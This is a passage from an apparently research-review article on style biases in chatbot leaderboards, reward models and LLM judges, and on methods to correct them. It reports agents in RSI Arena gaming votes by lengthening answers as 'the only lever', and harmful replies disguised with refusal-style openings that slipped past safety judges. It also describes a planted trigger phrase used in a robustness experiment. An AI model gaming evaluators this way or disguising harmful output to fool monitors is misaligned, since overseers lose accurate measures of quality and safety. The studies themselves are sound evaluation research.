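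The benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a model can be excellent at science questions and still explain things badly, and voters may be right to care about that. On Compar:IA, the models that voters preferred also tended to use more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), which could mean that formatting wins undeserved votes or that better models organize their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the formatting of answers while keeping the content the same.

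Such experiments would show whether formatting itself changes votes, but they wouldn't fully settle whether the change is a bias. A list of steps may be easier to follow than a paragraph with the same content, and a user who picks it for that reason is judging the quality of the answer. Someone still has to decide which kinds of presentation should count as quality, and test whether they help people understand or use the answer.

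### One coefficient for every vote

The standard regression also assumes that a feature has the same effect in every comparison. This assumption fails in several ways in the Compar:IA votes. For example, being one standard deviation longer raised an answer's odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. A single length coefficient will therefore correct too little for length among shorter answers and too much among longer ones.

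Bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 30.1% per standard deviation when users voted after one question, but by only 7.4% in longer conversations. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so this doesn't prove that they stop caring about bold text. But an average coefficient understates the effect after one question and overstates it in longer conversations.

The average can hide opposite effects on different tasks. Code blocks had no clear effect across all Compar:IA votes. But when Zilinskas and colleagues divided the votes by task, using a rough keyword classifier, code blocks raised an answer's odds of winning by 13.1% for programming and lowered them by 6.1% for writing. The effect of tone also depends on the request. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

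A leaderboard could estimate separate coefficients for each task or length range, but would have fewer votes for each estimate. Compar:IA's published votes don't identify users, so they can't be used to estimate a separate coefficient for each person. A few people who vote often and strongly prefer bold text could have a disproportionate effect on the coefficient.

The regression also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. In the full Compar:IA analysis, more varied vocabulary raised the odds of winning by 16.8% per standard deviation, more than bold text did (11.0%). Controls for length and Markdown leave this effect in the ratings. Varied vocabulary may be a sign of a more specific answer, so, as with lists, it is unclear whether a leaderboard should remove its effect.

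### The votes stay the same

Style control corrects the ratings but doesn't change the votes. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 56 of 100 comparisons, the regression can subtract the 43 rating points gained from length. It doesn't identify which of the 56 winning answers would have lost at equal length.

Style control adjusts the leaderboard's scores but leaves the votes unchanged, which matters when developers train on those votes. In 2025, LMArena released about 140,000 conversations with the original votes, along with counts of tokens and formatting for use in style control. A developer who fits a reward model to the votes alone will teach it the voters' taste in style. The developer can use the counts to correct for this, but has to build the correction into the training.

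RSI Arena shows what can happen without style control. Each agent received its model's conversations and the unadjusted votes on them, with no explanation of the patterns they contained. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its training answers and system prompt to get longer responses. Another chose between versions of its model using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length alone.

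The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. Its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind, even though style control should already have removed the benefit of length. The model's typical progress on 12 capability benchmarks, measured as a share of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA's assistant, rose by only 4 percentage points.

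One explanation is that the longer answers really were more useful, since a 61-token answer often leaves out something the user needs. Another is that the control was too weak for very short answers, where the Compar:IA votes suggest length has its largest effect. The ratings aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. But length doesn't explain every change. The Step-trained model gained 98 points relative to NVIDIA's assistant with answers of almost the same length as before, and the Astra-trained model stayed level with NVIDIA's assistant while cutting its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305.

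## Can a judge be trained or edited to ignore a cue?

To keep a reward model from learning voters' taste in style, a developer has to train it on different examples or edit the finished model.

### Training on cue-perturbed pairs

A judge learns to rely on style when style predicts the winner in its training data. If the better answers tend to be longer, the judge can get many pairs right just by picking the longer answer. Cue-perturbed pairs break this correlation by putting the cue on the worse answer.

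Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also trained judges in this way. They took a public set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and added new worse answers in three steps:

1. Keep the question and the better answer unchanged.
2. Have GPT-4o write another worse answer, which looks plausible but contains a subtle error and prominently displays a chosen cue.
3. Have GPT-4o compare the new answer with the better one, and discard it if it is no longer worse.

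One question is "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice. The new answer gives "undoubtedly" 666, which it calls universally recognized for its eerie connotations. Its confident tone is the cue, and 666 is the error. For cues outside the answers, such as majority claims, the researchers used the same changes as in the benchmark.

The check in step 3 removed 11.9% of the new examples. Since GPT-4o was checking its own output, the researchers repeated the check with Qwen3-235B, whose results matched GPT-4o's on 83.7% of the examples. Two doctoral students then read 100 of the examples that had passed. The order of quality was unchanged in 96 of them, but only 87 showed the intended cue.

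For reward models, Zhou and colleagues used a contrastive loss, which compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the score of the better answer, s⁻ is the score of the original worse answer, and each s̃ᵢ is the score of a new worse answer with a cue. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how much the highest-scoring worse answers dominate the loss. Suppose the better answer scores 2.0, the original worse answer 1.0 and a new, confident-sounding one 1.8. The loss is 0.59, but without the new answer it would be 0.13. Training therefore mainly widens the gap between the better answer and the confident one.

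Generative judges need a different method. The judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per cue. Then, during reinforcement learning, it writes four verdicts for each pair. Each verdict gets a reward of 1 if its choice is correct and 0 if not, minus 0.5 if the output breaks the required format. Training makes verdicts more likely if their reward is above the average of the four.

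The table compares ordinary training with training that adds either the cue-perturbed pairs or OffsetBias, a 2024 training set that doesn't target particular cues. The worse answers in OffsetBias contain serious errors but have superficially attractive qualities. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training data | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Sensitivity rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
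| Qwen reward model | ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 60.9 |
| | OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 61.4 |
| | cue-perturbed | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama reward model | ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 60.6 |
| | OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 | 60.0 |
| | cue-perturbed | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen generative judge | ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| | OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 51.4 |
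| | cue-perturbed | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |

Compared with ordinary training, training on cue-perturbed pairs lowered the sensitivity rate by 63% for the Qwen reward model, 70% for the Llama reward model and 48% for the generative judge. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions, the three judges lost 2.6 to 4 points. Each loss is small enough to be due to chance, but all three judges scored lower. On two other general benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, both reward models improved slightly and the generative judge got slightly worse.

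Most of the improvement comes from the data rather than the loss. Zhou and colleagues also trained the Qwen reward model on cue-perturbed pairs with an ordinary hinge loss, which only requires the better answer to score higher by a set margin. Its sensitivity rate was 14.4%, against 12.2% with the contrastive loss, and its JudgeBench accuracy was 63.1%, higher than with ordinary data. A developer might reasonably prefer the hinge loss with perturbed data.

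The hinge loss also gives the fairest comparison with OffsetBias, because the OffsetBias reward models used it too. With this loss, OffsetBias reached 29.6% and the cue-perturbed pairs reached 14.4%. But the cue-perturbed pairs cover the same twelve cue types as the test, which OffsetBias does not target. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing the cues in advance, but it is little evidence of how either judge would handle an unlisted cue.

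More cue-perturbed data is not always better. The generative judge was trained on one cue-perturbed pair for every four ordinary ones. When the researchers used equal numbers of each, its sensitivity rate was about the same (11.9%), but its accuracy on another general benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. Using two cue-perturbed pairs for every four ordinary ones gave a sensitivity rate of 15.1%, worse than either of the other ratios, so differences of a few points between training runs may be chance.

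### More accurate with the cue than without it

A judge that ignores a cue should be about equally accurate with and without it. After training on cue-perturbed pairs, all three judges were more accurate with the cues than without them. The Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of pairs without cues and 83.7% with them.

The published rates imply that adding the cues corrected about 60% of this model's wrong verdicts, compared with about 25% after ordinary training. Since most of the cues favor the worse answer, the judge may have learned to distrust them instead of ignoring them, which is also a risk when a judge is warned about cues. Its training data would encourage this distrust, because the added answers that display a cue are always the worse ones.

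Another possible explanation is that the benchmark's filter left rewritten pairs that are easier than the originals. This can't be the full explanation, since none of the 18 judges in the original test gained accuracy overall when the cues were added. But easier pairs could raise the accuracy of a judge that had merely stopped responding to cues.

A researcher could settle the question by putting the cue on the better answer. The gender and race tests come close, because they put the identity statement on the better answer, while the training data put it on the worse one. However, the headline results combine all the cues, so improvements on other cues could hide a growing bias against identity statements.

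### Pairs that change quality and pairs that tie

Another kind of training data removes the need to list the cues. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), introduces Crome, which teaches a judge what should matter and then shows it pairs whose differences should not affect its judgment.

A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The result is a pair of answers in which the better one is known. In the rail example, the model might add the missing fee to the polished answer, and the version with the fee should be the better one.

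Adding the fee also makes the answer longer, so the judge could learn the wrong lesson from this pair. Crome counters this with tie pairs. It takes two answers and places them under an unrelated question, such as how to repot an orchid. Neither rail answer helps with orchids, so the correct verdict is a tie, even though one is still longer or more polished than the other. The loss for a tie pair is

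tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. The training adds this to the usual loss for pairs with a winner. It also keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers taken out of their context. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, reward models built on three base models scored 6 to 8 points higher with Crome than with ordinary training, and 2 to 5.5 points higher than with RRM. Most of the gain over RRM came from the safety and reasoning categories. On the hardest chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six setups, by 1 to 3.3 points.

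RewardBench measures accuracy, so Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench to test robustness. It applies 23 kinds of change that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. With one base model, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23. But its accuracy fell by a relative 19.8% from RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of Crome's lead on the changed inputs therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original inputs, and only a small part from being less sensitive to the changes.

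A reward model could satisfy the tie pairs by giving every off-topic answer the same low score, without changing how it treats on-topic answers. The ablations suggest that the tie pairs do more than this, because judges trained with them were more robust than judges trained only on the pairs that change quality.

The researchers also tried other ways of making ties. In one, a model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. This did best on reWordBench, while moving answers to unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Rewriting is riskier because the new answer may not be as good as the better one, whereas moving answers to a new question leaves their text unchanged.

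Crome also depends on which model writes the pairs. Its lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points when the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's ability to identify what makes an answer good.

### Splitting what the judge knows

Before a reward model gives a score, it turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to split this state into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and to compute the score from the causal part alone. Their method, CausalRM, requires neither a list of cues nor new answers.

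Three additions to the usual loss shape the split:

- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.
- A reconstruction term requires the two parts together to reproduce the hidden state, so that the model can't simply discard information.
- A small extra network tries to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make it fail.

None of these terms specifies which features are irrelevant. If people in the training data prefer long answers, length predicts their preferences. The extra network would then remove length from the non-causal part, and length could end up in the part that determines the score. The limit on information might still remove it from there, but only if the content of the answers predicts the same preferences without it.

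In one experiment, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the better answers and 20% of the worse ones in the training data, so that it strongly predicted the winner. They then tested the models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in better and worse answers. Compared with training on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split it, lost 4.0. Limiting information may therefore account for much of the protection, and splitting it may add a little more.

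A fixed phrase is probably easier to ignore than length, which is related to content. Still, on math answers, CausalRM's average score varied less with length than those of the other models, which tended to score long solutions lower. CausalRM was also more accurate overall than an ordinary reward model, at 72.3% against 70.6% on the dialogue test set and 62.3% against 59.7% on other dialogue datasets.

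### Subtracting a length trend

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so several methods correct a finished reward model instead. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed number of points for each character. If the penalty is 0.001 points, an answer 500 characters longer than its rival loses half a point more.

A fixed penalty can't suit every model, because some favor length more than others and some dislike it. In a 2024 paper on reward calibration, Huang, Qiu and colleagues instead estimated the trend from the scores themselves:

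corrected score = raw score − expected score at that length.

The expected score comes from a regression that gives most weight to answers of similar length. If answers of about 2,000 characters average 3 points and those of about 500 average 2, the correction subtracts one more point from the longer answers than from the shorter ones. The correction needs no human labels but, like style control, it also removes any real difference in quality that correlates with length.

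*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested both corrections on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more attractive style in the benchmark's easy condition, and the worse answer does in its hard condition. A judge with no style bias should do about equally well on both. The table gives accuracy in percent for two reward models and the gap between the conditions. The last row shows a neuron-level edit described below.

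| Correction | GRM: easy / hard | Gap | FsfairX: easy / hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 / 45.7 | 41.0 | 88.4 / 49.8 | 38.6 |
| Fixed length penalty | 84.0 / 51.3 | 32.8 | 82.4 / 59.6 | 22.8 |
| Length-trend subtraction | 69.5 / 67.0 | 2.6 | 59.6 / 80.1 | −20.4 |
| Neuron edit | 86.2 / 47.6 | 38.6 | 89.0 / 49.0 | 39.9 |

Subtracting the length trend nearly closed the gap for GRM. For FsfairX, the same method turned a strong preference for attractive answers into a fairly strong preference against them. FsfairX's accuracy on the hard condition rose by 30 points, but its overall accuracy, which also includes a condition with matched styles, stayed at 71.3%.

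The trend can also mislead because it combines all questions, some of which call for longer answers than others, whereas a judge usually has to choose between answers to the same question. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on five reward models. Subtracting the trend reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. Among answers to the same question, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for three of the models it changed from positive to negative.

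### Removing a linear direction

Fein and colleagues proposed an edit that acts on the hidden state instead of the final score. To find the direction that represents a cue, they collect answers with the cue and matching answers without it. They average the hidden states in each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. The edit then removes that direction from every new hidden state h:

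h_new = h − α (p · h) p,

where p is the direction and α is the strength of the edit, normally 1.

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h. For these models, the edit is the same as subtracting α (p · h)(w · p) from the score, where w is the list of weights. The first bracket measures how strongly the answer displays the cue, and the second measures how much the model rewards it. If the model neither rewards nor penalizes the cue, the second bracket is zero and the score doesn't change. If the model penalizes the cue, the edit raises the score, so nobody has to choose the sign of the correction.

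The main length test uses school math problems. Each has a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer that is almost three times as long. The table shows how often, in percent, the correct answer beat the wrong one before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
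| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 | −5.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, gave wordy answers higher scores, while the four newer models gave them lower scores, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length. The edit closed about three-quarters of the gap for three of the newer models and about a quarter for the Skywork Llama model. It removed nearly all of DeBERTa's length bias, but this revealed that the model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

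A direction learned from math answers may not suit other tasks. On JudgeBiasBench, making the worse answer longer and the better one shorter made 38% of the Allen AI model's correct verdicts wrong, so it seems to favor longer answers there. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the edit raised the correlation between the model's scores and answer length from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended correction for a model that penalizes wordiness. If the model penalizes wordiness only in math, the edit may have added a length bias elsewhere.

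The edit also worked well on hedging. Before the edit, all five models penalized answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging a correct answer lowered its win rate against a direct wrong answer by 23 points on average. After the edit, the average penalty was close to zero. Hedging carries useful information, and the edited models still responded to it. On average, they preferred direct answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

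The strength of the edit can matter a lot. In another test, the answers ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between how much a model rewarded confidence and whether it had picked the right answer. For the Skywork Qwen 8B model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at normal strength but fell to 0.01 at 1.5 times that strength. For the Skywork Llama model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at normal strength and stayed at 0.35 at half strength. A developer would need some labeled examples to choose the right strength.

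The edit's effect on position bias varied by model. Reward models score one answer at a time, but a question may list several options, and the models favored options in certain places on that list. On math questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct option was 27.7 points, and the edit cut it to 4.3. For the Allen AI model it fell from 10.8 to 7.9, and for the Skywork Llama model it didn't fall at all.

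### Sycophancy and model style

Agreement with the user was hard to edit out. Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is Paris" to a question. They measured how often a wrong suggestion misled a model that would otherwise have been right, and how often a correct one helped a model that would otherwise have been wrong.

On MMLU, a large set of knowledge questions, the edit reduced the Allen AI model's rate of being misled from 50% to 36%, but it also reduced the rate at which correct suggestions helped from 83% to 37%. On math questions, the misled rate rose from 76% to 89% and the helped rate fell from 96% to 28%.

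The direction represents agreement in general, and agreeing is correct when the user is right. Distinguishing agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one requires information about whether the claim is true, and removing agreement from the judge's hidden state doesn't add that information. Padding an answer is different, because extra words rarely make it correct.

Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for certain models' writing styles as resistant. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model and found weak correlations with the reward, averaging about 0.1 in size, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

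The evidence that the style bias resists a linear edit is weaker than it is for sycophancy, because the researchers did not test such an edit on the rewards. Instead, they trained a simple classifier to detect style from the hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.66 to 0.85 before the removal and 0.53 to 0.62 after it. These scores look similar to those for length, which the researchers call removable. For the small Skywork Qwen model, the second classifier still detected length fairly well (0.77) but barely detected style (0.53).

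### Editing neurons and sparse features

A cue may involve many parts of a network. In CIRM, the method in the last row of the RM-Bench table, Shinoda and colleagues identify individual neurons that respond to five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold type. They calculated how closely each neuron's activity followed each feature on 500 sample pairs. When the model scores a new answer, they set the most closely correlated neurons to their median activity, so those neurons no longer distinguish one answer from another. The edit changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

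The edit avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, as the researchers stress, but largely by leaving the bias in place. The gap between the two conditions narrowed by 2.4 points for GRM and widened by 1.3 for FsfairX. In one example from the paper, FsfairX gives −3.03 to a well-formatted explanation of autumn leaves that invents an "autumn hormone", and −3.05 to the other answer. After the edit, the scores are −3.13 and −3.06, which reverses the order. A shift this small can decide a near-tie but won't overcome a strong preference.

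A neuron may respond to several things, so switching it off can also remove useful information. *BIASREDUCER*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), instead trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder, which describes the hidden state using a few active features at a time. The researchers assign one feature to each cue on a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy. They train each feature on natural differences between answers and on rewrites that strengthen or weaken its cue.

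For each cue, the method finds the direction in the hidden state that varies with the cue's feature and reduces that direction's weight in the final score. This is mathematically the same kind of edit as Fein and colleagues use, but applied to the weights instead of the hidden state. The two methods differ mainly in how they find the direction and choose the strength of the edit. This one picks the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount.

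The method also selects the edits for a new dataset, without using data on which answers people prefer. It ranks the cues by how strongly the scores vary with them on that dataset and by how much each edit would change the scores. For example, if the scores vary with length but hardly with confidence, it corrects length first.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard condition, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on a set of Arena votes in which style conflicts with the human choice. Further training with a method based on RRM raised it by only 4 to 5 points on each. These tests mostly measure whether a judge resists style, so a judge that had become biased against style could also score well. FsfairX gained far more on the hard condition when length-trend subtraction reversed its bias. Results on the easy condition would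 show whether these methods also reversed the bias.

### Labels, new cues and accuracy

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply and in whether someone must name the cue first.

| Method | Data needed | Must someone name the cue? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-perturbed pairs | preference labels and generated answers | yes | 3 to 4 points lower on JudgeBench, mixed elsewhere |
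| Crome | preference labels and generated answers | no | higher on average, sometimes below RRM on hard chat |
| CausalRM | preference labels | no | slightly higher on average |
| Length-trend subtraction | scores and lengths | length only | up to 29 points lower where the better answer is more stylish |
| Linear edit | answers with and without the cue | yes | at most about 2 points lower on RewardBench 2 |
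| Neuron edit | 500 labeled pairs | yes | almost unchanged |
| Sparse-feature edit | preference labels and rewrites, but no labels for a new dataset | yes, from a list | higher when style opposes quality |

The linear edit takes the least work to apply to a newly discovered cue. For open-ended questions, Fein and colleagues found a length direction without human labels by sampling 64 answers to each of 293 questions and comparing the two longest with the two shortest. They used this direction instead of the one they had learned from math, which is another sign that a direction may not transfer well between tasks.

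There is little evidence on how these methods handle cues that nobody named in advance. Crome has the most, because it was tested on reWordBench changes that its training did not include, but its accuracy still fell by about a fifth. CausalRM resisted a phrase that the researchers had planted in its training data. The other methods target listed cues, and even the sparse-feature method can only choose among cues for which it already has an edit. All of these tests also use fixed sets of answers, which is easier than training a policy against the edited judge, since training can find whatever the judge still rewards.

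Most of these methods require access to the judge's weights or hidden states, so people who use a commercial model as a judge can't apply them. The fixed penalty and length-trend subtraction require only the scores, but they correct only for length, and the FsfairX result shows how easily they can overcorrect.

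## Do the corrections work for ethical and harm judgments?

Most tests of corrections use questions with a checkable answer, so everyone can agree when a cue has misled the judge. Yin and colleagues, for example, used math, science or factual questions for five of their seven cues.

People often disagree about which answer is less harmful or more ethical. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a text can have several correct ratings for a property like toxicity, because the criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. Evaluators usually merge these ratings into one "gold" label, which hides the disagreement without producing a reference that everyone would accept.

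In ethical and harm judgments, a cue that sways the judge may also be part of what the judge should assess. An apology, for example, may make a refusal kinder, whereas an invented citation never makes a sum correct. Researchers have to decide whether kindness counts as quality before they can measure the bias.

### Apologies and answer order

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 pick the safer of two answers or call a tie. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that began by apologizing for not being able to respond. The rest of the text was identical, so they counted a tie as correct. In a more realistic test, they compared answers from two different models and measured how much a model's win rate changed when they added the apology to all its answers.

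The table shows both effects in percentage points, along with the effect of answer order on win rates. Positive numbers mean a preference for the apology or for the first answer.

| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, win rate | Order, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
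| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The apology scores are averages over both orders of the answers, so they measure the bias that remains after a position swap. GPT-4 Turbo still picked the apologetic copy almost every time. Other cues had smaller effects on win rates. Invented sources lowered them by up to 8 points, and wordier phrasing changed them by at most 2.

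The researchers also tried majority votes. Their best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because two of the judges had opposite position biases. The panel was much less sensitive to the cues than the typical single judge, but apologies and answer order still affected it. The effect of apologies is unsurprising, because two of the three judges strongly favored them and could outvote the third. The researchers chose the members using results from the same tests, so the panel might do worse on new data.

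How often a judge agreed with people was a poor predictor of its robustness. Command R Plus, the judge least affected by apologies, was among those that agreed with people least. The judges agreed with the human verdict on 62 to 71% of pairs overall, and on fewer than 60% of pairs about self-harm.

### Rewriting the style of an answer

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four models built to detect harmful answers. They had another model rewrite 100 answers as bullet points, as news or as a story, then asked a person to label the rewritten versions. The new labels matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

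Three of the four judges missed more harmful answers in the story versions. The share missed rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench judge, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer but wrongly flagged more safe answers. The sample had only 50 harmful answers, so the largest increase represents 12 answers. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, so style doesn't always make a judge more lenient. Eiras and colleagues did not test a correction.

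### An instruction that worked

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a correction in *Style Over Substance*. They added fixed sentences before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, then had eight judges (seven language models and a simple keyword filter) label every reply as safe or unsafe.

When a harmful reply opened like a refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Taking the majority of three repeated judgments only lowered this to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 changed 8.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%, and the safety model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more than it would from random variation.

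GPT-4o-mini's original prompt already included instructions to judge content instead of tone and a warning that a reply can begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. The researchers replaced it with a shorter prompt in which they told the judge to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to grade only whether the reply contained specific, usable harmful content. The error rate fell 91%, from 19.9% to 1.7%. But with the shorter prompt, when a refusal ended with a lecture about danger, the share of correct verdicts that changed to "unsafe" rose from 0.4% to 2.3%, a difference of a few replies. Both prompts mention tone, so it isn't clear which difference between them mattered.

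A refusal-style opening changes a reply's tone and also misrepresents what follows. Additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and ethical reflections, had much smaller effects, changing 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. With a warning at the end of harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 that it had previously missed and missed no new ones.

### Rubrics and safety policies

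Rubrics can make harm judgments more accurate. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write a separate rubric for each of 3,489 prompts. Each rubric lists the specific harms a reply might cause and exceptions such as neutral discussion of a concept. A reply counts as unsafe if it causes any listed harm and no exception applies.

These rubrics raised agreement with human labels on 236 replies from 87.3% to 95.3% for the judge Hy3, from 80.5% to 89.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 85.2% to 90.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Giving the judges the general policy for each type of harm hardly helped, so the benefit came from criteria specific to the prompt. With the rubrics, the judges also agreed more with one another. But the researchers didn't add or remove any cues, so we don't know whether the rubrics made the judges less sensitive to apologies.

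A rubric can also make a safety judgment worse. In one example from *RubricBench* (2026), a model wrote criteria that put following the user's instructions ahead of safety, which led the judge to accept content that broke the safety policy.

Splitting the verdict into parts may affect harm judgments less than the wording of the prompt does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. Half asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check a reply claim by claim, and half asked for one overall verdict. Claude labeled an average of 10.7% of replies harmful with the claim-by-claim prompts and 13.6% with the overall prompts. Across all 12 prompts, the share of DeepSeek V3's replies labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that range appeared among prompts that differed only in wording.

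Much of the disagreement was about copyright, where the harm rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is open to interpretation, while other cases may be clearer. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was best.

Judges may also fail to apply a policy that conflicts with their usual verdicts. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of user requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

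When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could apparently follow the definitions but had kept applying standards learned in training. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge will follow their decision about whether apologies should count. Neutral labels might help, but the researchers warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead.

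### Rating scales for sexism and toxicity

The format of the scale can change a harm rating even when the text and the criterion stay the same. In Padolsey's tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, judges gave an item an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from A to E, where A meant high sexism, the same item averaged 3.17. In smaller tests, letter scales also produced slightly harsher ratings for both toxicity and sexism.

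Padolsey's explanation is that judges learn from things like star ratings that higher numbers are better, so they hesitate to give a bad text a high number. But A is also a good grade, so by the same reasoning judges should have been reluctant to give it to sexist text. There are also no human ratings to compare against, so the letter scale may be too harsh rather than the number scale too lenient.

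Judges also tended to give lower scores for negative traits such as sexism when they rated several criteria together. For ambiguous texts, some models changed their classification every time Padolsey changed the prompt template or the order of the categories. A warning against position bias also backfired in the same project, so evaluators should test the scale and the prompt together before relying on either.

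### Moral dilemmas

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested whether reordering and relabeling the options removes bias from moral verdicts. Ten recent models answered questions about 20 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others. If a model answers that it approves of an action, it should also answer that it doesn't oppose the action.

With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias in an ordinary yes/no test. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied both the order of the options and the meaning of each label. Under these conditions, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether it asked if Luna approved or if Luna opposed. The effect was 0.42 out of a maximum of 1, and it fell to 0.22 at the highest reasoning level tested.

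Combining the answers to the "approve" and "oppose" questions cancels this tendency. Another solution is to have the model answer in free text and a second model classify the decision. Two classifiers from different developers agreed on 99.3% of these answers and never assigned opposite decisions. The classified decisions also correlated with the models' ratings on numerical scales, typically at 0.87.

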